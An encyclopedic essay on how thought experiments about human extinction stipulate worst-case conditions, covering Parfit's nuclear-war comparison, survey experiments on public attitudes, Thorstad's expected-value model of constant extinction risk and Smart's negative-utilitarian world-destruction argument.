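# Stipulating worst-case conditions in thought experiments about existential risk

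## What it means to rule out every escape

A thought experiment is an imagined situation used to test a claim or principle by asking what would follow in that situation or how we should judge it. Its stipulations are the conditions a reader must accept as true within it, however unlikely they would be in reality. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Thought experiments about existential risk often contain worst-case stipulations, which remove escape routes, the ways people might avoid the harm or survive it. They may stipulate, for example, that nobody is immune, nobody is out of reach, and nobody with extraordinary abilities comes to the rescue. Writers in moral philosophy, physics and the study of new technology rely on such stipulations, though critics object that they rig the answer.

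The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual procedure as picturing a situation, letting it run or doing something to it, seeing what happens and drawing a conclusion. Brun's *Thought Experiments in Ethics* (2017) pairs the scenario with a question and separates the result a person reaches inside the scenario from the conclusion they then draw about something outside it. Worst-case stipulations come early in this sequence and determine which question the reader is answering.

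For example, a laboratory can run an experiment that would cure a common and painful disease if it succeeds, but might also release a virus that kills whoever catches it. Should the laboratory go ahead?

A reader will probably assume that some people are immune, since in most epidemics some are. The reader would then be judging a catastrophe with survivors, and people disagree about how much worse extinction would be. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of public attitudes, describes one view on which extinction is bad mainly because everyone now alive would die, so a disaster that killed nearly everyone would be almost as bad. Testing that view requires a case with no survivors, which the stipulation that nobody is immune provides.

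Others will reasonably think of submarine crews, Antarctic stations and remote islands. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 study that compared places by their resilience to nuclear war, large eruptions, pandemics and several other catastrophes, found that geographic isolation was among the most common advantages, but that no place on Earth is resilient to all of these catastrophes. Stipulating that the virus reaches every inhabited place doesn't weaken this evidence, but it makes the evidence irrelevant to the answer, because the question is no longer about geography.

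If the laboratory case allows a brilliant virologist to find a cure on the last day, two readers who agree entirely about the value of human survival may still disagree about the case because one has more faith in virologists. Ruling out such a cure removes that source of disagreement.

Worst-case stipulations can also rule out time to prepare. With ten years' warning, people could stockpile food, build shelters and work on vaccines, and much of the ethical interest would lie in who pays for this. If the virus spreads silently and kills within a week, nobody can do anything useful after the release, so the whole decision has to be made before the experiment.

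The four closures narrow the question to how bad the end of humanity would be compared with going without the cure. They fix what follows a release but not how likely a release is, which the word "might" leaves open. Any answer is therefore conditional. It holds if the stipulated conditions hold, but it does not establish how likely they are.

Ruling out every escape is normal in a thought experiment. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) says that an author picks a scenario that captures the relevant dimensions "regardless of its likelihood as a possible future". It also says the scenario should not make its conclusion trivial, but extinction cases can easily do so. If the author stipulates that a virus kills everyone, the extinction is not a finding. The case can only teach us about something the author did not stipulate, such as whether a cure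 would be worth the risk.

### The least convenient possible world

The blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, named this way of ruling out escapes and illustrated it with a well-known puzzle about organ transplants. A doctor has ten patients, each dying for lack of an organ. A healthy traveller with no family walks into the hospital. May the doctor secretly kill him and give his organs to the patients?

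One man told Alexander that the transplants in the puzzle wouldn't work, because the patients' bodies would reject tissue from a random stranger. This is a fair medical point, but if it were his real reason, he would have to approve of the killing in any hospital that happened to have a good match, and he presumably doesn't. So Alexander asked him what he would do in the least convenient possible world, where everyone's tissue is compatible with everyone else's.

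*Least Convenient Possible World*, a short wiki entry by Vladimir_Nesov, a_soulless_automaton and Grognor, presents the technique as a discipline for people who are objecting to an idea. They assume that every detail goes against their objection and see whether they still object. If they do, the detail was never their reason. Alexander thought two replies were honest. One can reject the whole basis of the argument, or one can accept it and name the fact that keeps it from applying to the real world. He wanted to stop people from mentioning the fact and saying no more, because that leaves unclear which of the two replies they mean.

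"Least convenient" means least convenient for the person answering, not necessarily worst for the people in the scenario. Universal tissue compatibility, for example, would help transplant patients. In extinction cases the two usually coincide, because the details readers use to avoid the question are nearly always ways for somebody to survive. Adding horrors that don't rule out any way of avoiding the question makes the scenario grimmer without making the question clearer.

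Ruling out escapes can also take several rounds. One reply to the transplant puzzle has the ten patients draw lots, so that one of them dies and the other nine get the organs. To preserve the original question, the author has to add that only the traveller is a match. An author can also miss an escape altogether. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite because a spear thrown at its supposed edge would either fly on, so there was no edge, or bounce back, so something lay beyond. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we have since learned of a possibility he missed, which is that space could be finite and have no edge, in the way a circle has no end. Similarly, a scenario that rules out four escapes may leave a fifth that nobody has noticed, and then its readers could be answering different questions without knowing it.

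### Fighting the hypothetical

Philosophers call it "fighting the hypothetical" when someone answers a thought experiment by disputing its stipulations. The standard illustration is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workers and the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. A student who answers "I'd call the police" has not addressed the question of whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five.

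The main complaint against someone who escapes a thought experiment is that she has changed the subject without admitting it. Brun lists a few ways of doing this, including refusing to deal with the case and filling in details that favour one's own view. He adds that nobody can dismiss an unrealistic case as irrelevant when the claim being tested is universal. If I hold that the number of lives never matters morally, my claim also applies to the driver of a runaway trolley, even though runaway trolleys are rare.

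But the student's response has some merit. Brun also records the objection that a forced choice may exclude the right answer, which in this case might be to try to save all six people. We would want a real driver to look for a third option. The forced choice also obscures questions about how the situation arose, such as who is responsible for the runaway trolley. The virus story obscures similar questions, such as why a single laboratory gets to decide and why it can't run the experiment somewhere better sealed. If someone uses the story to argue for a rule about real laboratories, the rule should mostly address these questions. The philosopher Henry Shue has raised this kind of objection to stories in which torturing one captive is certain to save a city.

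Some stories also leave out so much that a reader can't answer responsibly. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, defends imaginary cases in general, but he holds that a reader is entitled to ask what else would have to be different for a fantastic one to be true. A reader might ask, for example, how the virus gets into a submerged submarine. If the reader can only think that somebody is spreading it on purpose, they may be judging a murder when the author meant an accident. The question is a request for clarification, and a good author should welcome it.

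My hypothetical student would do best to answer the question as set and then object, making clear that her objection concerns what follows for real trolleys. She can still make all her points this way. But if the scenario contradicts itself or is too thin to support any answer, she has to object first. Psychologists have tested how far people can accept stipulations, even when they try to, using a version of the trolley problem set on a footbridge.

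### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to sort the escape routes. It divides an extinction risk into three stages, in which the risk starts to cause damage, grows into a global catastrophe, and then reaches everyone. Each stage has its own layer of defence. Prevention stops the catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global once it has started, and resilience keeps some people alive even after it has become global.

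In the virus story, natural immunity and remote islands belong to the resilience layer. The virologist's cure counts as response if she finds it while the outbreak is still local, and as resilience if most people are already dead. Warning time helps with every layer.

None of the four closures rules out prevention. The laboratory can still decline to run the experiment, and without that option there would be nothing to decide. An author who also rules out prevention can still ask how bad the outcome would be, but not what anyone should do about it. So when a scenario is said to make all defences fail, a reader may want to check whether that includes the decision the scenario is supposed to be about.

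The layers also make it possible to do some arithmetic. Suppose that prevention, response and resilience each fail one time in ten, and that a failure in one has no bearing on the others. Then the chance that all of them fail is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

Now add a shared cause, something that disables all three defences at once. It might be a war that ends laboratory inspections, scatters the medical teams and cuts off the islands' supplies. Give it a probability of 1 in 50, and suppose that when it does not happen the defences behave as before. The chance of total failure becomes

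1/50 + (49/50 × 1/1,000) = 0.02098,

or about 1 in 48. That is roughly twenty-one times the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for about 95 per cent of it.

Someone who studied each defence separately would miss nearly all of this, because each one's failure rate has risen only from 10 per cent to 11.8 per cent. Multiplying the three new rates together, as if the defences were still independent, gives about 1 in 600.

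The shared cause also changes what one ought to do. The wiki entry *Defense in depth* notes that when the layers multiply, halving the chance that a threat gets past any one of them halves the total risk. In the first calculation, cutting one defence's chance of failure from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 lowers the chance of total failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. With the shared cause present, the same improvement lowers it only from about 1 in 48 to about 1 in 49, so most of the effort should go into reducing the risk from the war.

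A thought experiment that stipulates total failure is equally consistent with both calculations. Because it starts after all the defences have failed, nobody can infer from it whether the chance of that happening was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 48, or whether a shared cause was involved.

### Assuming the worst, predicting it, and choosing by it

An author who writes "suppose nobody is immune" is assuming the worst, while one who writes "nobody will be immune" is making a prediction that needs evidence. The evidence for a catastrophe that nobody survives is thin. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, judges extinction from exogenous threats, those that humans do not bring about, to be extremely unlikely. It finds a strong case for preventing nuclear war, pandemics and environmental degradation, but calls it unclear how plausible they are as causes of human extinction.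 These findings don't count against the virus story as a thought experiment, but they would count heavily against anyone who treated it as a forecast.

Maximin, by contrast, is a rule for choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the laboratory goes ahead, the worst outcome is that everyone dies. If it doesn't, suppose the worst outcome is that the disease goes on hurting people as it does now. Under maximin, the laboratory should stop whether the chance of a release is one in ten or one in a trillion, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. Its defenders like this when nobody knows the probabilities, but to its critics the rule seems to prevent anyone from ever doing anything.

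Accepting a worst-case stipulation does not commit a reader to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A reader can agree that extinction would be far worse than going without the cure, then multiply that harm by the probability of a release and conclude that the laboratory should go ahead. Maximin also cannot rank the options if all of them could end in extinction. For example, abandoning the experiment might leave us defenceless against a natural virus that the research would have taught us to stop.

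People who plan for real emergencies also assume bad outcomes, but much less extreme ones. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July, is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It relies on the reasonable worst-case scenario, which the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* defines as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The UK Health Security Agency uses the same kind of scenario to assess health threats and says explicitly that it is not predicting the most likely course of events.

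The pandemic entry concerns "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified. The planners assume that half the population falls ill, and they put the likelihood at between 5 and 25 per cent over five years. They advise businesses to prepare for long staff absences, and they ask voluntary groups to help with vaccine rollouts and practical care for patients. This advice assumes escape routes, since it relies on healthy staff to cover for absent ones and on a vaccine to roll out. The same preparations would be useless in the virus story, which rules out every escape. Planners therefore have a good reason to leave such a story out, but that reason doesn't apply to philosophers.

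Placing a risk in the register also requires a probability, which a stipulation of total failure does not provide. The register sorts risks into likelihood bands, the lowest of which is under 0.2 per cent. If the figures in the worked example covered five years, the 1 in 1,000 chance would fall in the lowest band. The 1 in 48 chance, about 2.1 per cent, would fall two bands higher, between 1 and 5 per cent.

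### Internal and external validity

The philosopher James Wilson has proposed judging thought experiments by two standards that social scientists apply to real ones. Internal validity is how far a thought experiment yields a confident, unbiased judgement on the point it is meant to test. External validity is how far a judgement that is correct inside the imagined situation also holds outside it. Dowding, who uses the same terms, illustrates external validity with an imagined laboratory study in which a candidate's hair colour slightly affects how people say they would vote. Even if the study were flawless, the effect might vanish in a real election, where voters know much more about the candidates.

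Worst-case stipulations tend to help by the first standard. Ruling out the virologist and the islands removes differences between readers that have nothing to do with the value of human survival, so their judgements are easier to compare. But such stipulations tend to hurt by the second standard, because each one takes the story further from any decision a real laboratory will face. Past a certain point they also hurt by the first, because the story becomes so strange that readers start supplying their own explanations, as with the submarine.

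Dowding suggests that every thought experiment built on certainty or infinite value may have zero external validity. He discusses a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Nearly all of Haidt's subjects called it wrong, and many gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the danger to a child. Dowding grants that a philosopher might find nothing wrong if the story is exactly as told, but he puts its external validity at zero because real contraception can fail and real people reveal secrets. The same would seem to apply to a thought experiment about a virus that is certain to kill everyone.

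Whether this is damning depends on how the author uses the case. Dowding distinguishes five uses: to illustrate a point, to serve as an analogy for a real problem, to compare with a similar case, to test a general theory, and to represent the structure of a problem, as a simple game can represent a failure to coordinate. He argues that critics should say which use they are attacking and why the case fails in that use. If someone offers the virus story as an analogy for a real laboratory's decision, its certainty is a serious fault, because the people making that decision most need to know how probable the various failures are. The virus's improbability doesn't matter if the story is meant to test the theory that extinction is bad only because of the deaths it involves, since that theory is supposed to hold for improbable deaths too. Even then, Dowding thinks a single case can give us strong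 reasons to doubt a general moral theory but is rarely enough on its own to refute one.

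## Parfit's war that nobody survives

The best-known test of the theory that extinction is bad only because of the deaths it involves comes near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). Parfit asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He assumes that peace is best and the war that kills everyone is worst, and asks which of the two differences is greater. He expects most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. He believes that the difference between the 99% war and extinction is "very much greater".

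The number of deaths alone can't support Parfit's claim that going from the 99% war to extinction is worse than going from peace to the 99% war. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill only another 80 million. Parfit appeals instead to the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history took a day, he writes, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. This is accurate, since one second of such a day covers about 11,600 years. The survivors of the 99% war could still have descendants throughout that future, but extinction would leave none.

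Parfit expects support from two groups who agree on little else, so an objection to utilitarianism is not enough to defeat his argument. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in all three probably lie ahead. Parfit's example of a young field is non-religious ethics, which he says many people have studied systematically only since about 1960.

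Someone who thinks the world already has enough people can still agree with Parfit about the war. Earlier in the book, he considers a view on which extra happiness adds value only up to some limit within any one period. That limit applies to each period separately, and extinction would rule out happiness in all later periods.

### Why "nobody" has to mean nobody

Suppose the worse war kills all but 8,000 people, who find one another, have children and eventually repopulate the Earth. The death toll is almost unchanged, at 99.9999% of humanity. But the step from the 99% war to this one now adds about 80 million deaths and perhaps a slower recovery. Parfit's reason for calling that step the greater one no longer applies, though it would if the last 8,000 also died.

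Unlike most moral arguments, Parfit's works only if the reader accepts one detail exactly as stated, which is that nobody survives the war. Imagining a few families alive in a bunker causes the same confusion as the brilliant virologist did in the laboratory case.

The stipulation also has to rule out descendants, because the argument depends on humanity having none. If the 8,000 survivors were scattered, sick and unable to have children, humanity would still die out some decades later, and the case would belong with Parfit's third outcome. A war that kills 100% is the most direct way to guarantee that humanity has no descendants.

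His comparison is untidy because the step to extinction still includes 80 million deaths. A reader who calls the total war worse might be thinking only of those deaths.

### Two worlds with ten billion deaths each

The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), compares two worlds while holding the number of deaths equal. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, so one billion survive in World A and none in World B. Is the catastrophe worse in World B? And if one person caused both, did that person do anything extra wrong in World B?

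Torres sorts the answers by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an equivalence view, only the process matters. Ten billion people died in the same way in both worlds, so the catastrophes are equally bad and the person responsible acted equally wrongly in both. The argument is that once everybody is dead, humanity's absence can't harm anyone. It appeals to people who think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody who actually exists at some time. They also have to accept that if everyone freely chose not to have children and humanity died out over a century, nothing bad need have happened. Some people find that obviously right, while others think it refutes the view.

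On a further-loss view, World B is worse by the total value of whatever extinction prevents, such as happiness or discoveries. Both of Parfit's groups hold views of this kind. Because the loss is the same however humanity ends, these views have an uncomfortable consequence. If the future is valuable enough, even a voluntary and peaceful ending could be worse than a catastrophe in which billions die painfully and the survivors recover.

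Torres's design shows more clearly than Parfit's whether a reader sees any further loss at all, but less clearly how large the reader thinks that loss is. Someone who thinks World B is slightly worse has a further-loss view, yet may still reject Parfit's claim that losing the future is worse than 7.92 billion deaths.

Making the deaths equal also makes the populations unequal, since World A contains a billion bereaved people living in ruins and World B contains no one. An equivalence theorist who counts the survivors' grief and hunger might even judge World A to be worse. To block that answer, the author would have to stipulate that the survivors cope fairly well, which is a strange stipulation for a worst-case scenario.

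### Scheffler's asteroid and the world without children

Both cases involve sudden mass death, and readers who picture it may find it hard to think about anything else. Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) removes the mass death in two stages. In the first, his doomsday scenario, you live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler conjectures that most people would still be appalled, and that many of their projects would seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, might wonder who would be left to benefit from a cure.

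Everyone else still alive on that day dies early and violently, perhaps including your children, and this could explain the horror. To rule out that explanation, Scheffler borrows a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which human beings have become infertile. Everyone now alive can live to a normal age, and humanity ends when the last of them dies. He thinks that we would still lose interest in many activities, and concludes that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than we usually notice.

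This is a conjecture about how people would react, and even if it is right, it doesn't settle the dispute between the two views. The people in the infertile world know that extinction is coming. If this knowledge makes their lives emptier, it harms people who exist, and an equivalence theorist can count that harm as part of going extinct. To exclude this harm, an author would have to add that nobody ever finds out.

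### Asking the public

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber report experiments that tested Parfit's guess about "most people". They replaced his "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and changed the nuclear war to an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make it more plausible that humanity could recover.

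Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which was greater, the difference between the first and second outcomes or the difference between the second and third. Besides this plain version, one version described a catastrophe affecting zebras, and another described one that sterilized people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to think about the long term to the plain version. In the fourth, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone dies. The table gives the percentage who, like Parfit, thought the difference between the second outcome and extinction was greater.

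| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit guessed correctly that most people would disagree with him about the plain version. Fewer than a quarter of participants in either public sample agreed with him, although nearly nine in ten of the people who named existential risk as their most important cause did.

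The experimenters think that ordinary participants focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra version supports the claim about victims if people feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans. But people are also used to thinking of animals as species that need conserving, which may be a separate reason they paid attention to extinction.

In the sterilization version, which resembles Scheffler's infertile world, nobody dies. The share of participants who thought the last step, from 80% to everyone, was greater doubled in the British sample, but in the American sample the rise from 19% to 29% fell just short of statistical significance. Most participants in both countries still thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% was greater. They may not have been overlooking anything, since being unable to have children is itself a harm, and the first step inflicts it on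 four times as many people as the last.

The reminder had a clearer effect, raising agreement from 23% to 50% in Britain and from 19% to 39% in the United States. It was an instruction in bold type to consider the long-term consequences, so some participants may have given the answer the experimenters seemed to want. Still, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit, which fits the idea that many of the others hadn't thought about the future.

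The percentages leave out everybody who ranked the outcomes in some other order. This exclusion matters most for the Oxford students, because 34 of the 99 who read the plain version never reached the second question. The 37% is therefore 24 of the remaining 65. Some of the test statistics printed for the British sample don't match its counts, so the percentages are more reliable.

The American and Oxford samples were replications, and apart from the sterilization result, the pattern held up. A later set of surveys, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shows what people have in mind when they think about extinction, though it did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said that extinction within the next hundred years would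 be bad, while about a fifth to a quarter thought it would be neither good nor bad. Among the reasons for calling it bad, the American participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. So further losses matter to the public, even if they rarely decide how people answer Parfit's question.

Most participants also assumed, unprompted, that extinction would come through a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved a great deal of suffering. An author interested only in the loss of the future therefore needs to specify how extinction happens, because readers will otherwise imagine something terrible.

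Judging extinction to be terrible didn't lead people to make preventing it their top priority, either. When American participants ranked eight issues for society to work on, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, below law and order and above transport. In a separate experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. When these participants then answered the same question about extinction, their median answer was 9.5%, compared with 20% among those who hadn't considered the city. But when they weighed preventing extinction directly against healthcare or education, they gave it no more priority than the others did.

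### The survivors' future

In other words, Parfit claims that the 99% war is closer in value to peace than to extinction. If extinction scores 0 and peace scores 100, the step from the 99% war to extinction is the larger one only when that war scores above 50, meaning it preserves more than half of what peace would have been worth.

Suppose the survivors have a 40% chance of a complete recovery and otherwise die out, and that the future is so valuable that the deaths in the war barely affect the scores. The 99% war then scores about 40. Going from peace to that war loses 60 points, and going from that war to extinction loses 40, so Parfit's ordering is reversed even for someone who shares all his values. A longer future wouldn't restore his ordering, because it increases both losses in the same proportion.

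The argument therefore depends on a stipulation that Parfit doesn't state, that the survivors of the 99% war probably go on to a long future. The philosopher David Thorstad makes it explicit when he retells the case in *High Risk, Low Reward*, saying that civilization "could, and likely would, be rebuilt" after that war. Parfit's own stipulation, that nobody survives, rules out recovery from the other war.

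Participants in the experiments who read the plain version learned nothing about the survivors' prospects. Anyone who expected the survivors to starve could agree with Parfit about the value of the future and still see a greater difference between no catastrophe and one with survivors than between that catastrophe and extinction. Participants given the long-term reminder read that recovery was possible, while those given the version with a very good future read that humanity "eventually recovers to its original size". *The Psychology of Existential Risk* attributes the further rise, from 50% to 77% in Britain, to the quality of the future. But the two versions also differed in how certain recovery was, so the experiment can't separate the two influences.

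### What a constant risk does to the argument

For humanity to get Parfit's billion years, the rebuilt civilization would also have to survive dangers of its own. Many philosophers who follow Parfit believe both that extinction risk is high (Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six) and that reducing it is astronomically more important than tackling problems such as poverty. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the first belief undermines the second. He uses a model he credits to Ord and grants that these philosophers are right to maximize expected value.

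In the model, each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. Each century also carries the same probability of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the world is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

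If r is 20%, the terms are 0.8v, 0.64v, 0.512v and so on. The endless series adds up to only 4v, the value of four centuries that are certain to happen.

Now let somebody cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in any later century. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. If humanity does survive it, it gets the value of the century, v, plus everything that can be expected afterwards, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. So the value of the cut is

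fr × v/r = fv.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk, because r cancels out. Suppose that r is 20% and f is 10%. The risk falls from 20% to 18%, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v, a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2% in every century, a 10% cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but survival is worth less. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth v, one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical. An action that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

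Some people will object that later centuries should count for more, because they may contain more people living better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the 10% cut is worth 0.5v at a constant risk of 20% and 50v at a constant risk of 0.2%. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v and 49,950v respectively. Growth therefore makes the cut more valuable, but mostly when the risk is low. Making the cut permanent helps surprisingly little. Without growth, reducing the risk in every century by 10%, from 20% to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of v.

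At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity would have about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries, and almost no chance of lasting the billion years at stake in Parfit's war. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, which is ten million centuries, the risk per century would have to be below roughly 1 in 14 million.

A high constant risk can even reverse Parfit's ordering. Suppose the survivors need several centuries to rebuild, those centuries count for nothing, and the 20% risk per century continues throughout. If rebuilding takes three centuries, the survivors retain 51% of the expected future that peace offered, so the step from the 99% war to extinction is only slightly greater than the step from peace to the 99% war. If it takes four, they retain 41%, and the step from peace is greater. Counting the rebuilding centuries as worthless is harsh, but *High risk, low reward* also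 supposes that recovery from the 99% war would take centuries.

None of this refutes what Parfit wrote. He says that if we don't destroy mankind, the few thousand years so far "may be only a tiny fraction" of civilized history. His conclusion holds if the future is long.

### Whether the risk will fall

The most promising reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought technological civilizations pass through a "time of perils", when they are powerful enough to destroy themselves and haven't yet learned to avoid it. If humanity is in such a period and gets through it, later centuries could be very safe, and surviving this century would be worth far more than 5v.

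Thorstad works this out too. Let the dangerous period last N centuries at risk r, after which the risk drops permanently to s. The safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s to those who reach it, and the 10% cut has the value

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds fv. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of being safe. If r is 20%, the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, the first term is about 0.04v and the second about 16v, so the cut is worth about 160 times as much as it was under constant risk. The total falls to 2.8v if the danger lasts ten centuries, and if it lasts fifty, the cut is worth almost no more than under constant risk.

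The length of the dangerous period matters so much because humanity has to survive every century of it to benefit. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance on every day of a year. The first person should do a great deal to stay alive until Monday, while the second would do better to enjoy the time left, because they are almost certain to die within the year even if they survive today.

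So the reply needs risk to fall soon and steeply, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting that. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, partly by becoming more united. But uniting humanity would give a country with 5% of the world's population only twenty times as many people to protect, and two countries already have over 15% each. Thorstad thinks the required fall is orders of magnitude larger than that would justify. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that societies spend more on safety as they get richer. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who think the risk is high mostly blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, because a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it.

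Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Advanced AI might also end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage the risks, but Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too complicated to settle in the same paper.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the 20% and points out that even a constant risk might be much lower. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% a century, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that is too high by a factor of at least ten. Someone who finds the two equally credible should average the value of the world under each risk, rather than the risks themselves. In Thorstad's model the world is worth about 9.5v on Stern's figure and 99.5v on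 a tenth of it. The average, 54.5v, corresponds to a constant risk of about 1.8% a century, which is much nearer to Ng's end of the range.

A proportional cut is still worth fv when the constant risk is lower, but removing a particular threat is worth more, because that takes a fixed number of percentage points off the total. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the total risk is 20% a century and 0.5v when it is 2%.

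The same reply quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If humanity has even a 1% chance of lasting Parfit's ten million centuries once it gets through this one, that chance alone is worth 100,000v, and cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 2,000v instead of 0.1v. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad (2022) concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. A hypothesis that is probably false can still have a better than 1% chance of being true, although this one would also need the later risk to fall to around one in ten million a century.

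## The ruler who could end the world painlessly

Parfit's argument assumes that a long human future would be worth having, which is incompatible with some moral theories. Negative utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it leads to no more suffering than any other available act. On this view, happiness matters only when it changes how much someone suffers.

Karl Popper proposed that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism*, a two-page note in *Mind* in 1958, with a story about a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, some people now alive will certainly suffer before they die naturally. Using it would prevent that suffering and cause none, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thinks we would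 regard this as wicked and concludes that the theory is mistaken. According to *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019), Ingemar Hedenius had made the argument in Swedish three years before Smart, against his own theory.

The argument's two premises are that negative utilitarianism would require the ruler to use the weapon and that using it would be wrong. Smart's stipulations support only the first premise, and he relies on the reader's judgement for the second.

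### What each stipulation blocks

Smart also discusses ordinary murder. Oddly, a negative utilitarian can object to one murder more easily than to using the weapon to kill all eight billion people. A murder victim's family will grieve and may lose its income, and a society with no rule against murder would be a frightening place to live. If everyone dies together, nobody is left to grieve or be afraid.

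Killing everyone also weakens a defence that Popper could have used. He had two further principles, which Smart shortens to "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a ruler who destroys the world looks like a tyrant. Smart replies that we oppose even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and in this case nobody would be left to suffer it. A follower of Popper could insist that tyranny is wrong whether or not it causes misery, but the objection to the ruler would then rest on something other than suffering.

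The weapon kills instantly and painlessly, so nobody panics or spends their last hours in dread, and dying adds no suffering to weigh against the suffering it prevents. Smart doesn't strictly need the weapon to be painless, since he thinks the toothache and illness ahead of most people would outweigh a brief stabbing. But if it were painful, readers would have to estimate and compare two amounts of suffering, whereas a painless weapon reduces suffering if it prevents even one toothache.

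The last stipulation is certainty. Smart says it is certain that people would otherwise suffer, but he describes the weapon only as capable of destroying humanity, so readers have to assume that it will work.

Together these stipulations bring Smart's story close to the least convenient possible world for a negative utilitarian.

### Would the weapon work?

Suppose that 100 units of suffering lie ahead if the ruler does nothing, and that a failed attack would leave survivors who suffer 1,000 units between them. If the weapon works with probability p, the expected suffering from using it is (1 − p) × 1,000 units, which is less than 100 only if p is above 90%. With a weapon that works 80% of the time, the expected suffering is 200 units, so a negative utilitarian should not use it. This is a good reason for a real ruler not to attack. But if the author stipulates that the weapon can't fail,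 using it leads to 0 units of suffering instead of 100.

Knutsson collects several other practical replies. If only humans died, wild animals, many of which suffer badly, would have more room and no humans to help them. The author can answer by having the weapon kill every sentient being on Earth, which Smart may have intended anyway, since he suggests that the ruler would save the animals too. Beings that suffer might then evolve again, so the author makes the Earth permanently sterile. But our descendants might have relieved suffering elsewhere in the universe, and without them a crueller civilization might spread through space. To remove this reply, the author has to add that no other sentient life exists or ever will.

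The weapon is now much stranger than the one Smart described, but negative utilitarianism still applies because it is a claim about every possible act.

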